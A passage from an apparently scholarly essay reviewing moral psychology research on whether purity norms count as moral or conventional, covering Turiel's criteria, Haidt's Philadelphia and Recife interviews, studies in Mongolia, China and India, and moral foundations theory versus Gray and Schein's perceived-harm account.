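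Even so, 87% of the low-status children in Recife said that going without a school uniform was wrong in other countries too. So when they said the same about eating the dog, that was weak evidence that they saw it as a moral wrong. Shweder could reply that these children had little idea of convention, as he thought was true of people in Bhubaneswar. The study cannot show whether that explains their answers or whether they wanted to please the interviewer.

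The low-status adults in Philadelphia provide much better evidence. This table gives the percentage of each group of Philadelphia adults who judged that the act would be wrong in other countries.

| Story | Low status | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A girl pushes a boy off a swing | 87 | 67 |
| A boy goes to school without his uniform | 10 | 7 |
| A man eats with his hands | 23 | 3 |
| A woman cleans her bathroom with the flag | 50 | 3 |
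| A son breaks his promise to visit the grave | 40 | 20 |
| A family eats its dead dog | 57 | 7 |
| A brother and sister kiss | 80 | 17 |
| A man has sex with a dead chicken | 87 | 23 |

The adults outside the McDonald's understood that customs differ, and nine in ten thought that another country could do without school uniforms. But they didn't see having sex with a chicken as a matter of custom. As many of them thought it was wrong everywhere as thought the same of hurting a child.

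This pattern also helps answer an objection raised two decades later. In *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014) gave American adults the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. (If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs five cents, though most people first think of ten.) They then asked about acts that harm others, such as fraud, and acts that need not harm anyone, such as wearing pajamas to work or consensual sex between adult siblings. People who did better on the test were less likely to treat the harmless acts as wrong regardless of social norms. Neither their politics nor their education fully accounted for the difference.

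One explanation is that Turiel's questions are hard to answer. A participant has to imagine a place where nobody objects to the act and then judge it there. Someone who is poor at this kind of counterfactual reasoning may instead judge the act as they would at home. The researcher will then record a moral judgment even though the participant regards the rule as a convention.

Royzman and colleagues did not test this explanation on Haidt's status groups, and it fits some of them badly. If the low-status adults in Philadelphia could not imagine a society with different rules, they should have had the same trouble with the uniform rule. The explanation is more plausible for the children in Recife.

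The correlation may have another cause. A reflective person may at first think that sibling incest is morally wrong, look for a victim, find none and change her mind. Royzman and colleagues themselves conclude that reflection may help to set the boundaries of the moral domain. If so, people who reflect less have made a real moral judgment that more reflective people have given up. It may be a bad judgment, but the psychologist is trying to classify it.

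### Incest and disgusting table manners

Haidt's opponents had already found something similar, though they had good reason to prefer a different result. The students who condemned incest in Turiel's 1991 study typically didn't cite harm, and they condemned it whether or not the law allowed it. Their answers therefore address the question about authority that Haidt left out.

Those students also show that educated Americans don't always respond like the ones Haidt studied in Philadelphia. Only 17% of the Philadelphia group thought it wrong everywhere for a brother and sister to kiss. But the two groups judged different acts, and a kiss may have seemed too minor to condemn in every country.

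In *Norms with feeling*, Shaun Nichols (2002) asked participants about disgusting table manners, such as a dinner guest who spits into his water glass before drinking from it. They thought this breach of etiquette was wrong whatever the authority said. Nichols argued that people's emotions give such rules their special force, and suggested that disgust might be enough to make people treat a rule as more than a convention. If he is right, a purity norm could seem independent of authority just because breaking it is revolting, even if no one believes that it does harm.

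However, Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron ran the case again in 2009 and asked whether anyone would be negatively affected. 71% of participants thought someone would be, which is unsurprising because the other guests have to watch. Since most participants had a possible victim in mind, Nichols's result doesn't show that disgust was enough by itself. The finding is less of a problem for Haidt, whose stories described acts done in private to avoid this issue.

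### Turiel's own questions in Mongolia and China

Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016) later combined taboo stories like Haidt's with both of Turiel's questions. In *Are there different moral domains?*, they gave questionnaires to 266 university students in Ulan Bator, Mongolia, and assigned each student at random to one pair of stories. They chose most of the stories to represent moral foundations theory, Haidt and his colleagues' view that morality rests on several distinct concerns, including purity.

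In the purity pair, a man eats his dog after a car has killed it, and another man with a terrible stomach ache relieves himself in an empty Buddhist temple. Students who thought the act was wrong then said whether it would still be wrong if an authority they trusted and respected said it was not, and whether it would be wrong in a country where everyone thought it was fine. Finally, they said whether the act hurt someone "physically or psychologically" and whether it was unfair to anyone.

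In the table, "moral pattern" means that a student answered "still wrong" to both of Turiel's questions. Some rows have slightly smaller totals in the last column because a few students skipped the later questions.

| Story | Students asked | Thought it wrong | Gave the moral pattern | Of these, saw neither harm nor unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punching a stranger for fun | 43 | 41 | 34 | 0 of 34 |
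| Eating one's dead dog | 47 | 37 | 25 | 3 of 23 |
| Relieving oneself in a temple | 47 | 35 | 29 | 3 of 28 |
| Cleaning a toilet with the flag | 42 | 40 | 34 | 14 of 30 |
| Using a picture of the Dalai Lama as an archery target | 42 | 22 | 17 | 8 of 17 |
| Eating noodles with one's hands | 41 | 27 | 18 | 13 of 17 |

More than half of the students treated eating the dog and fouling the temple as moral wrongs by Turiel's standard, and religious students did not give the moral pattern significantly more often than non-religious ones across the stories as a whole. At first sight, this fills the gap that Haidt left. The last column spoils it. Nearly all the students who gave the moral pattern for these two stories also thought that the act hurt someone or was unfair, so the answers fit Turiel's criterion quite well. (The students answered the questions about harm after they had condemned the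 act, so some of them may have been looking for a reason.)

The flag looks like a better example for Haidt, since 14 of 30 saw neither harm nor unfairness. But Berniūnas and colleagues warn that some students may have misunderstood the question about other countries, apparently imagining a Mongolian abroad cleaning the toilet with a Mongolian flag.

Of the students who thought it wrong to eat noodles by hand, two-thirds gave the moral pattern, almost exactly the same proportion as for the dog story. Most of the students who gave that pattern saw no harm or unfairness in the act. Either these students regard some table manners as moral rules, or Turiel's two questions produce "moral" scores too easily. Berniūnas and colleagues lean towards the first explanation and suggest that eating noodles by hand may strike Mongolians as indecent and disgusting. Either way, a high score for a purity norm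 means less in a sample where etiquette scores nearly as high. The moral pattern was significantly more common for harm and fairness than for the two etiquette stories, but the difference between purity and etiquette was not significant.

In *Beyond the Moral Domain*, Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) gave 566 people, mostly students, at Liaoning University in Shenyang, China, three stories each from a set of 21. They again looked for a moral pattern, in which people thought an act wrong even if their own society and the people they respected did not, and wrong in a country where everyone accepted it. Results for the three purity stories differed so much that asking about only one could have given a misleading picture of purity in China. The moral pattern appeared in 82% of answers about not washing one's hands after using the toilet, 33% of those about an old man's chopsticks, and 5%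 of those about revealing clothes.

87% of participants showed the moral pattern for spitting, which the researchers classed as uncultured behaviour, and 72% showed it for cheating in an exam. Across all the stories, participants' ratings of how "uncultured" an act was predicted the moral pattern best, followed by ratings of the suffering it caused. Ratings of how disgusting it was did not add significantly to the prediction.

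Spitting and unwashed hands are poor examples of harmless wrongs, though. On a seven-point scale, participants leaned towards agreeing that each caused suffering (4.6 and 4.8) and agreed more clearly that each was unfair to others (5.7 and 5.6). As Turiel would expect, the purity story that participants rated most harmful got the most moral answers, and the one they rated least harmful got the fewest. But three stories are too few to settle much, and harm did not significantly predict the answers when the researchers analysed the purity group alone.

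The Chinese results also include mixed norms that Turiel's scoring has no name for. For talking loudly on a bus, 76% said it would be wrong even if their own society accepted it, but only 48% said it would be wrong in another country that accepted it. More than a quarter therefore held a rule that did not depend on public opinion at home, but did not apply it to a country that accepted the behavior.

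*Moralization East and West*, another comparison by the Berniūnas group, used the same test in China, the United States and Lithuania. Chinese participants moralized only slightly more than the Americans and Lithuanians did in the areas that Haidt's theory lists. The difference was much smaller than the one between the two groups of adults in Philadelphia, who lived within walking distance of each other.

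### What the studies establish together

Some people judge an act wrong everywhere while saying that it hurts nobody, so it is false that people moralize an act only when they cite harm, injustice or a violated right. The low-status adults in Philadelphia are the clearest example. Turiel's students who condemned incest, and a minority of the Mongolians, also judged an act wrong even if an authority permitted it. A defender of the harm-and-rights criterion has to say either that these people sense a harm they don't report or that their judgments are moral in form but should be called something else.

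The frequency of such judgments varies widely with the act and with who is asked. In Philadelphia alone, the percentage who thought a harmless act was wrong everywhere ranged from 3% (students judging the flag act) to 87% (low-status adults judging the chicken act). These results don't fit a general claim that people treat purity norms as moral, or that they treat them as convention.

There is also less evidence for purity norms than for harmless wrongs in general. When Haidt and colleagues asked adults for their reasons, only 12% of the answers mentioned disgust, human dignity, the natural order or sin, and most of those were about the chicken story. Adults of low socioeconomic status more often talked about respect and duty, or just repeated the rule, as in "Because it's wrong to eat your dog." That answer may express a purity norm, loyalty to a pet, or a conviction the speaker has never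 had to explain.

Finally, the researchers wrote or chose all these stories, and most of the adults who judged them were in their late teens or twenties. Better evidence about the aunt who eats fish would come from asking devout Hindus in her community whether her meal hurts anyone, including her husband's spirit, and then putting both of Turiel's questions to those who say it doesn't.

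## Do religions and languages draw the moral line in the same place?

Turiel's questions never use the word "moral", so the psychologist decides whether a participant's answers count as moral. A more direct way to find the limits of someone's moral domain is to ask them which of their judgments are moral. Machery (2012), in *Delineating the Moral Domain*, describes a questionnaire that he, Stich and Joe Henrich designed to do this without first deciding what morality is. Levine, Rottman and colleagues (2021), in *Religious Affiliation and Conceptions of the Moral Domain*, later used it to compare four religious groups and a secular one in the United States, and found that the groups differed in which judgments they considered moral.

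### Fifty norms and five groups

The groups were Hindus, Jews, Mormons, Muslims and secular people, with about 50 participants in each. Two informants from each religion listed norms that people in their community follow, and the researchers picked ten of these norms at random for each religion. They added ten norms from outside the four religions, such as not killing people for no reason and not eating pasta with one's fingers.

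For each norm, participants said how far they agreed that people in their own community should follow it. The researchers then asked, "Is that a moral judgment or some other kind of judgment?" and participants answered on a seven-point scale. Because the question is about the participant's own answer, a norm can count as moral even if people reject it. For example, one item said that many members of the Kuna tribe in Panama think thieves should have their hands cut off. An American who finds that appalling will probably call his objection a moral judgment.

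Levine and colleagues found each group's boundary with cluster analysis, which sorts items by how similarly participants rated them. The algorithm joins the most similar norms into small clusters, then joins those into larger ones. They stopped before a merger that would have combined norms with very different ratings, and treated the cluster with the highest average rating as the moral one. They therefore didn't have to decide in advance which norms were moral.

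| Group | Of the eight norms in the secular moral cluster | Norms of the group's own religion | Native English speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 8 | | Over 90% |
| Jewish | 8 | No others | Over 90% |
| Mormon | 8 | 7 more | Over 90% |
| Muslim | 7 | 9 of 10 | 66% |
| Hindu | No clear clusters | No clear clusters | 36% |

The eight norms that secular participants treated as moral all concern harm, justice or rights. Five came from outside the four religions, including the norms against killing and against hurting animals for fun. The other three came from the Jewish, Mormon and Muslim lists.

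Seven of the ten Jewish norms formed their own cluster among the nonmoral norms, so the Jewish participants did not regard them as ordinary customs. Mormons also grouped most of their religious norms together, but as a branch of the moral cluster. Muslims mixed theirs with the rules against harm. The main results held when Levine and colleagues repeated the study with new samples.

### Trouble for both theories

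Social domain theorists expect everyone to reserve morality for harm, justice and rights. The secular and Jewish participants did so, but the Mormons and Muslims also included many norms that have little to do with any of the three. Supporters of moral foundations theory have argued that religion widens the moral domain, which fits the Mormons and Muslims but not the Jews. Levine and colleagues object that both theories treat religious people as a single group.

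Supporters of either theory could reply that they use "moral" in a technical sense. Turiel wrote in 1983 that his terminology did not necessarily match general usage, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. On this view, a Muslim who calls eating halal meat a moral matter may be using the word differently, and a psychologist would have to ask her Turiel's questions to find out how she regards the rule. Levine and colleagues did not do this. To check their questionnaire, they had 143 other Americans rate breaches of some of the norms on ten scales. Participants judged breaches of the moral norms more wrong, more harmful and more deserving of punishment, but none of the scales measured whether they thought an authority could permit the act.

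The technical reply is fair, but if social domain theorists define morality for their own purposes, their research can't show what ordinary believers mean when they call a rule moral. Levine and colleagues think the reply is even less convincing for moral foundations theory, whose supporters set out to describe moral differences between cultures and between political groups. It is hard to do that without asking what those groups regard as moral.

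### What the lists contained

The results are less informative about purity norms than they first appear. Only one of the ten Muslim norms fell outside the moral cluster. The list included three purity norms (eating only halal meat, avoiding homosexual acts and, for women, not hugging men), so Muslim participants must have treated at least two of them as moral. But they must also have treated as moral at least one of two norms that look more like etiquette to an outsider, serving the eldest guest first and not leaving shoes upside-down.

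The Jewish list contained nothing about food. Its norms included having at least two children, paying for their education, listening quietly when elderly people speak and marrying another Jew. Because the informants didn't mention keeping kosher, we don't know whether the Jewish participants would have called it moral. The contrast between Jews and Muslims may therefore come partly from which norms each list happened to include. Similarly, Mormons extended morality beyond harm and rights, but their list mostly covered matters such as baptism, donations to the Church and weekly letters to missionaries.

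Levine and colleagues also found that, in all five groups, the more strongly participants felt for or against a norm, the more they tended to call their judgment moral. A Muslim participant who calls the halal rule moral may partly mean that it matters a great deal to her.

The Hindu result is the hardest to interpret. Cluster analysis has no test of statistical significance, so the researchers can say only that 50 people were enough to reveal a boundary in the other groups. They suggest that the Hindu participants may have come from very different traditions, or that the question missed a distinction they do make. Language is also a concern, since most of the Hindu participants were not native English speakers. Repeating the study did not remove this problem, because the second set of samples had a similar mix of native languages.

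None of the samples represents a whole religion, and the groups probably also differed in ethnicity, education and family history. Politics does not explain the pattern, because the Jewish participants did not differ significantly from the Muslims in political attitudes. Strength of faith does not seem to explain it either, because the two Jewish samples differed in how religious they were but drew the same boundary.

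### Norms that bind only members

A person can call a rule moral and still think it applies only to her own people. Levine and colleagues asked what people in the participant's community should do, so their data cannot distinguish a Muslim who thinks everyone should avoid pork from one who thinks only Muslims should.

Nucci and Turiel did ask about outsiders, and their Orthodox Jewish participants are the clearest case. These children judged it wrong to break various religious norms whatever an authority said, but they did not think the norms applied to people outside the religion. In the two-by-two table of authority independence and generality, these norms belong in the mixed cell for norms that bind only members.

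Believers' views of religious authority affect whether they think a religious rule can be changed. *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Rosas, 2012) reports figures from Nucci's interviews with religious young people. Over 90% of the Catholics said it would be wrong for religious authorities to remove rules against acts such as stealing, but only 40% said it would be wrong for the Pope to remove rules about religious or even sexual behaviour. A high percentage of the Orthodox Jews thought that religious authorities could not alter their religious rules, and on average, 60% of the fundamentalist Christians thought the same about theirs.

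Rosas attributes the difference to where each group locates final authority. Orthodox Jews and fundamentalist Christians locate it in scripture, as God's direct word, rather than in any religious official. When the interviewer asked about God instead, around 90% of these two groups said it would be wrong even for God to change moral rules, but not wrong for God to change rules about religious behaviour. *The Role of Religion in the Domain Theory of Moral Development*, a 1997 dissertation on 51 Orthodox Jewish adolescents, found a similar contrast between moral and nonmoral religious rules.

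A Catholic who thinks the Pope could lift a sexual purity norm gives the answer that Turiel associates with convention, but she may still think the norm binds her completely until he does. Researchers who score the norm as conventional based on her answer may be measuring her beliefs about the papacy more than how seriously she takes the norm.

In *Reasoning About the Scope of Religious Norms*, Srinivasan, Kaplan and Dahl (2018) asked 100 Hindu and Muslim children in India, aged 9 to 15, whether the norms of one religion applied to members of the other. The study took place where religious differences can lead to violence. In one story, recounted in Quartz's *Kids in India might be the future of religious tolerance*, a Muslim called Masood eats beef. Most of the children said that this was okay because he was not Hindu. The children preferred their own religion, according to a UC Santa Cruz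 article (2018), but the researchers found no evidence that they rejected the other religion's norms.

The rule against beef is a good example of a purity norm because it protects an animal that Hindus hold sacred. The children's answer about Masood shows that they did not apply the rule to everyone, but it does not show whether they thought an authority could change the rule. They may have regarded it either as a convention or as a norm binding only on Hindus.

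Masood's case also shows a weakness in Turiel's question about other countries. Suppose a researcher asks two Hindu children whether eating beef would be wrong in Brazil. One says yes, thinking of Hindus who live there, and the other says no, thinking of Brazilians in general. They may hold the same norm, but the researcher will record only the first child's norm as general. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking separately about a Hindu abroad and a Muslim next door.

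Levine and colleagues think the contrast between members and outsiders may partly explain their results. Mormons and Muslims seek converts and Jews generally do not, and people who hope everyone will join their religion have a reason to regard its rules as rules for everyone. The idea is plausible, but Levine and colleagues did not test it. Srinivasan and colleagues' findings do not fit it well, because the Muslim children belonged to a religion that seeks converts and still showed no sign of rejecting Hindu norms. But these were children in India, and the adults around them might have answered differently.

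### Does "moral" translate?

A questionnaire that asks people whether a judgment is moral works only if they understand the word in roughly the same way. *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"* (Berniūnas, 2019) gives reasons to doubt that they do. Mongolian had no term for "morality" until the start of the Soviet period, when the current one, *yos surtakhuun*, appeared. *Yos* can mean a rule, a custom, an order or etiquette, and *surtakhuun* roughly means what someone has been taught. The term appears in newspapers and children's books, so it is not just a scholar's invention.

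Berniūnas asked 49 Mongolians, mostly university students, to list behaviours that are *yos surtakhuungui*, the dictionary equivalent of "immoral". He compared their answers with lists that Dranseika and colleagues published in 2018. In that study, Americans listed "immoral" acts and Chinese participants listed acts that are *bu daode*, the standard Chinese translation. The table gives the most common answers and the percentage of participants who mentioned each.

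| Americans (60) | Chinese (57) | Mongolians (49) |
|---|---|---|
| Killing, 82% | Being loud, 49% | Disrespect, 33% |
| Stealing, 78% | Littering, 47% | Lying, 16% |
| Cheating, 42% | Spitting, 42% | Disturbing or burdening others, 16% |
| Rape, 40% | Cutting in line, 26% | Being uncultured, 14% |
| Lying, 33% | Cheating, 25% | Spitting and stealing, 12% each |

Only two of the Mongolians mentioned killing. Another 46 participants listed behaviours that *are* yos surtakhuun, and 41% of them mentioned respect. An earlier study had found a similar Chinese result. According to Berniūnas, Buchtel and colleagues found in 2015 that Canadians and Australians mostly listed harmful or unfair acts as immoral, while people in mainland China associated *bu daode* with littering and spitting rather than killing.

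Berniūnas concludes that "moral" is a culturally biased term and unsuitable for research across cultures. He also argues that the sharp line between morality and convention is a feature of Western thinking about conduct rather than of human psychology in general. The first conclusion is much better supported than the second. A list records what comes to mind when someone hears a word, and people can leave out an act that they would condemn if a researcher described it. In Berniūnas's earlier study in Ulan Bator, most of the students' answers about punching a stranger fit the pattern Turiel counts as moral, although few Mongolians think of violence when they hear *yos surtakhuungui*.

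The lists were also short, about three items each, perhaps partly because the task came at the end of a longer questionnaire. Berniūnas warns that older people and herders might emphasise different things.

Machery, whom Berniūnas quotes, proposes a more general argument. Every language seems to have words for "ought", "good" and "bad". If the distinction between moral and nonmoral norms were equally basic to human thinking, every language should have words for it too, and many don't. But people can make a distinction without naming it. American four-year-olds treat hitting and pajamas differently on Turiel's test without having to define "moral". The missing words are therefore a reason to doubt that everyone has the Western concept, but they don't show that people without the word see no difference between cruelty and bad manners.

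None of the three lists gives much support to the idea that purity is central to morality outside the West. The most frequent Mongolian answers include no rules about sex or food. Incest and adultery appear in the American list, though only 5% and 13% of participants mentioned them. However, what Mongolians call respect may include some purity norms. According to Berniūnas, Mongolians believe people should respect nature by not polluting it, because spirits own the land. A researcher could classify polluting a spring as disrespect, harm to a spirit or defilement of a sacred place, and the Mongolian word would be consistent with all three.

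The translation problem applies to the Hindus in Levine's study. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they may distinguish one kind of serious norm from another, but with a word that does not match the English "moral". A researcher in Bhubaneswar would do better to ask people Turiel's two questions in their own language than to ask whether the rule about fish is moral.

### When harmful acts fail the test

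So far, the dispute has been about whether purity norms can produce the same answers on Turiel's test as rules against harm. That comparison assumes that rules against harm reliably count as moral on the test. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) point out that researchers had checked this almost entirely with schoolyard acts such as pulling hair, even in a study of murderers with psychopathy.

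Kelly and colleagues used a website to ask 1,635 adults about a wider range of harmful acts. Each participant read about an act, said whether it was OK and then judged it again under different circumstances. In one pair of stories, an officer gives a drunken sailor five lashes, either on a cargo ship 300 years ago or on an American ship in 2004. Many participants thought the whipping was OK 300 years ago but not in 2004. Other pairs varied what the authorities allowed. The table gives the percentage of participants who said the act was OK.

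| Act | When an authority prohibits it | When no authority prohibits it |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing commandos during training | 9 | 58 |
| Hitting | 14 | 52 |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 5 | 44 |
| Whipping | 6 | 22 |
| Abusing prisoners | 1 | 15 |
| Pulling hair | 4 | 14 |

Many participants therefore condemned a plainly harmful act only when it was not permitted. The results vary a good deal, though, and 85% still condemned the abuse of prisoners when nobody had prohibited it. The slavery stories are also weaker evidence than Kelly and colleagues suggest. The researchers describe a "dramatic" difference between the 11% who thought slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome and the 7% who said the same of the American South, but around nine in ten participants condemned it in both places. The order of the stories also significantly affected the answers in most scenarios.

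One pair of stories involved a purity norm instead of a harmful act. Most participants (74%) said it was OK for people in foreign cultures to eat parts of their dead relatives' bodies at a traditional funeral, and 56% said the same about a small group in Northern California. Some Americans evidently made allowances for custom, even though the researchers chose this case to provoke strong feelings. But about a quarter condemned the practice even in a culture where it was traditional.

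### Replies to Kelly

Rosas argues that most of the authority stories mix two rules. When a teacher permits hitting, a participant may consider both the moral rule against hurting people and the school's rules. A participant who answers that hitting is "OK" may mean only that it breaks no school rule. Rosas recommends asking whether an authority could rightly change the moral rule, as Nucci did with religious children. He adds that the sailor, the spanked pupil and the abused prisoners had all done something wrong. People may think that authorities can decide how to punish offenders without thinking that authorities can permit harm to the innocent.

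The second point is convincing for those stories. The first is a problem for social domain theorists, because Turiel's standard question also asks whether an act would be all right if a teacher allowed it. If that wording can make a moral judgment look conventional, researchers may have missed moral judgments about purity norms in the same way. Rosas does not claim to explain the slavery result, which he calls a difficult challenge.

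Machery describes a 2009 study in which Paulo Sousa and colleagues used similar stories but also asked people to explain their answers. The results were much like Kelly's, with about half of participants accepting the abuse of trainee soldiers if an authority had approved it. But participants often explained that the soldiers had consented, or that the harm would do some good. Sousa and colleagues therefore denied that people were treating the rule against harm as a convention.

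Machery objects that this reply protects Turiel's theory from almost any result, since people who accept a harmful act will usually mention some benefit. His objection works well against the appeal to benefits. A minority of participants accepted the torture of terrorists when an authority allowed it, and torture violates the victim's rights whether or not it is useful. The objection works less well against an appeal to consent. A commando who has agreed to rough treatment has arguably waived a right, so someone who accepts his training can still believe that violating rights is always wrong.

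These objections are harder to apply to Fessler and colleagues' 2015 study in seven societies, because neither a teacher's permission nor the punishment of an offender can explain why participants judged theft and rape less bad when the acts were distant in time or place. But participants still condemned the distant acts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics have challenged the methods and analyses of both Kelly's study and Fessler's.

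If even part of the evidence holds up, lack of generality is a poor reason to deny that a purity norm is moral. Some Americans condemn an officer who whips a sailor today but excuse one who did it 300 years ago. Few psychologists would conclude that these Americans regard the rule against whipping as mere custom. Psychologists should be equally slow to conclude this about a Hindu who would never eat beef but doesn't object when his Muslim neighbour does.

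## Is purity a separate kind of moral concern or a kind of perceived harm?

Haidt's team interviewed adults outside a McDonald's in Philadelphia, and some of them condemned acts that they thought hurt nobody. Haidt came to believe that such people have a moral concern with purity separate from their concern about harm. The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein think instead that people who condemn an act on moral grounds see harm in it, even if they can't easily name a victim. The harm-and-rights criterion leaves out part of morality if Haidt is right. If Gray and Schein are right, the criterion may be sound, and the mistake was to apply it with too narrow an idea of harm.

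### Moral foundations theory

Haidt and Craig Joseph first described moral foundations theory in 2004. According to the theory, people are born prepared to develop several kinds of moral concern, and each culture builds its own morality on them. The original five foundations were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care and fairness protect individuals, while the other three hold groups together. The list expands on Shweder's three ethics, and purity roughly corresponds to his ethic of divinity.

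The theory includes an evolutionary explanation of purity. Rotten food and corpses can make people ill, so ancestors who found them disgusting had an advantage. People then came to feel a similar aversion to acts that need not spread disease, such as sacrilege or sex they regard as unnatural. On this account, someone can feel that a visitor has defiled a shrine without believing that anyone has suffered.

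Supporters don't claim that their list of moral foundations is final. In 2013 they set out five tests for a foundation, which *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) summarises. People must commonly use the concern to judge others and react automatically to breaches of it. The concern must also be widespread across cultures, have a good evolutionary explanation, and be supported by evidence that people are innately prepared for it. Purity could meet all five tests even if the people who care about it see impurity as harmful.

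### How the questionnaires measure purity

Most of the evidence comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a 30-item survey that Jesse Graham, Haidt and others published in 2011. In one half, participants rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. For purity, these include whether someone did something disgusting and whether someone acted in a way that God would approve of. In the other half, they agree or disagree with statements, such as that chastity is an important and valuable virtue, or that people should not do disgusting things "even if no one is harmed".

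These questions differ from Turiel's. A father may call chastity a virtue because he thinks casual sex hurts young people, but his answer raises his purity score as much as if he thought casual sex was defiling. The questionnaire also doesn't show whether he thinks people in other countries are also obliged to be chaste.

In the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers have replicated this pattern several times. People with high purity scores also tend to attend religious services more often, feel disgust more easily, value self-discipline and disapprove of casual sex. In a 2012 study by Koleva and colleagues, scores on the questionnaire helped predict people's positions on "culture war" issues even after the researchers controlled for political ideology and religious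 attendance.

Some of these results may follow from the choice of items. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, point out that conservatives were already known to moralize chastity, so an item about chastity all but guarantees them a higher score. They suggest that purity might look like a liberal concern if the item were about yoga as a purifying practice. Some evidence for this comes from *Liberals condemn sacrilege too*, a 2015 paper that Haidt himself co-wrote about the desecration of Cerro Torre, a mountain in Patagonia.

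The item about God causes a similar problem, because an atheist is unlikely to score highly on it even if he feels strongly about defilement. Crone and Laham (2023) examined four samples totaling 8,005 people and found that a single purity item, which served as a proxy for religious identification, caused problems in comparing religious with nonreligious people.

Comparisons between countries were even less reliable. In 2011, Graham and colleagues found that participants from Asia cared somewhat more about purity and loyalty than Western participants did, but everyone in that comparison had volunteered on an English-language academic website. When other researchers tested a short version of the questionnaire in 27 countries, people's answers didn't group into the five foundations consistently enough to compare national scores. Iranians and Americans also responded to the items so differently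 that their raw scores weren't comparable, and the researchers had trouble translating the statement about "unnatural" acts into Persian.

### The revised questionnaire

Atari and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire to fix these problems, using data from 25 populations. They tried 116 statements on 3,360 people in India, the United States, Iran, Ecuador and China, and dropped those that worked badly. They then tested the remaining statements on 3,902 people in 19 populations, in local languages, and compared the finished questionnaire with other measures in a further 1,410 people in three populations. The final version has 36 statements, six for each of what are now six foundations, because the researchers split fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit). They define purity as intuitions about avoiding "bodily and spiritual contamination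 and degradation".

According to UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, people in WEIRD nations endorsed purity and loyalty least. Both were substantially more important in countries such as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco. This fits the charge of parochialism well, because the psychologists who left purity out of morality mostly lived in the places where people care about it least.

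There are still two reasons to be cautious about the national figures. Only people educated enough to complete an online survey took part, as the researchers acknowledge in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024). In Haidt's interviews in Brazil and Philadelphia, the less educated adults moralized most, so the survey may understate how much some populations care about purity. Atari and colleagues also wrote many of the statements about emotional reactions, because they think people make moral judgments quickly and automatically. Someone could therefore score highly partly because impurity upsets her, whether or not she thinks it wrong.

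The larger difficulty is that both sides can explain the result. Egyptians may care more about purity as such, or they may be more likely to believe that impurity damages the soul, the family or society. To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know whether people judge purity violations differently from harmful acts.

### Does it matter how much, or how often?

Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, tested whether the size of a violation matters less to judgments of impurity than to judgments of harm. A drop of sewage ruins a glass of water almost as thoroughly as a cupful does. If people think of moral impurity in the same way, a small violation should seem nearly as bad as a large one, whereas harm should seem worse as it increases.

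They wrote pairs of stories and varied the amount or frequency in the same words for both. These are four of the eight pairs.

| What varied | Harm story | Purity story |
|---|---|---|
| Once or frequently | A person starves a goat | A person has intercourse with a goat |
| Small or large | A person throws a rock at a farm animal | A person eats some flesh from a dead person |
| One or 20 | A person punches other people | A person inappropriately touches corpses |
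| Two or 50 | A person kills deer while hunting | A person draws graffiti on churches |

In the first study, 177 Americans rated how morally wrong harmful and impure acts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The larger or more frequent version of a harmful act scored about 15 points higher than the lesser version, but the difference was only about four points for impure acts. A second study with 81 people found almost the same result, with differences of 12 and three points. The amount affected participants' judgments less when they considered an act more impure.

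This is the best evidence here that people think about purity in a distinctive way, but it doesn't show that they saw the impure acts as harmless. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 100, participants in the second study gave the purity stories an average of 55, which is clearly below the 68 they gave the harm stories but far above zero.

Another explanation from Gray and colleagues is that the purity stories are odd. They summarise a 2015 paper in which Gray and Jonathan Keeney argued that researchers kept comparing familiar, serious harms such as murder with bizarre, less serious purity violations such as eating pizza off a corpse. When studies controlled for oddness and severity, the apparent differences in how people think about harm and purity disappeared. Oddness could matter because doing something very unusual even once, such as having sex with a goat, reveals a lot about a person, and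 doing it again reveals little more.

Rottman and Young matched their harm and purity stories for severity, so the criticism about severity doesn't apply. They chose not to match the stories for oddness, because they think seeming unnatural is part of what makes an act impure. This may be true of bestiality, but it is false of many purity norms. Many Muslims, for example, know someone who drinks alcohol and don't find it strange. A better test would compare common purity violations like drinking with equally common harmful acts, in a community that takes the purity violations seriously. If the amount still mattered less for drinking than for hitting, oddness couldn't explain the difference. Rottman and Young tested only Americans recruited online, few of whom would have had strong views about pork or alcohol.

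### The perceived-harm theory

Gray and Schein think people recognise immoral acts by comparing them with a mental template in which an agent intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. They call this alternative the theory of dyadic morality because it always involves such a pair. The closer an act seems to this template, the more immoral it seems. A man who beats a child fits it perfectly. Someone who burns a holy book in private fits it less obviously, but a believer may see damage to God, to the burner's soul or to a society that is losing its faith.

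Gray and Schein's theory concerns the harm that people perceive, whether or not a researcher can verify it. It therefore builds on Turiel's reply about the widow's fish. Turiel appealed to beliefs that people can state, such as that a spirit will suffer, but Gray and Schein think that people often perceive harm intuitively, before they have worked out who the victim is. If so, Haidt's participants may have perceived harm even when they said that nobody was hurt.

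DiMaggio, Gray and Kachanoff (2023), in *Purity is still a problem*, call the harms behind purity norms "abstract", meaning that they are indirect and only some people perceive them. Their example is the diet that Oriya Brahmans eat in mourning. The mourners believe that the diet processes the pollution of a death, but also that breaking it harms the dead person's soul by delaying its reincarnation.

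Gray and his colleagues have also tried to detect perceived harm without asking about it directly. In one experiment, participants read about supposedly harmless violations, such as rubbing faeces on a Bible, and then rated a child as expressing more suffering. In another study, participants rated Haidt and Graham's examples for both harm and impurity. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match, so they hardly seemed to measure different things. Participants even rated the harmful acts as more impure than the impure ones.

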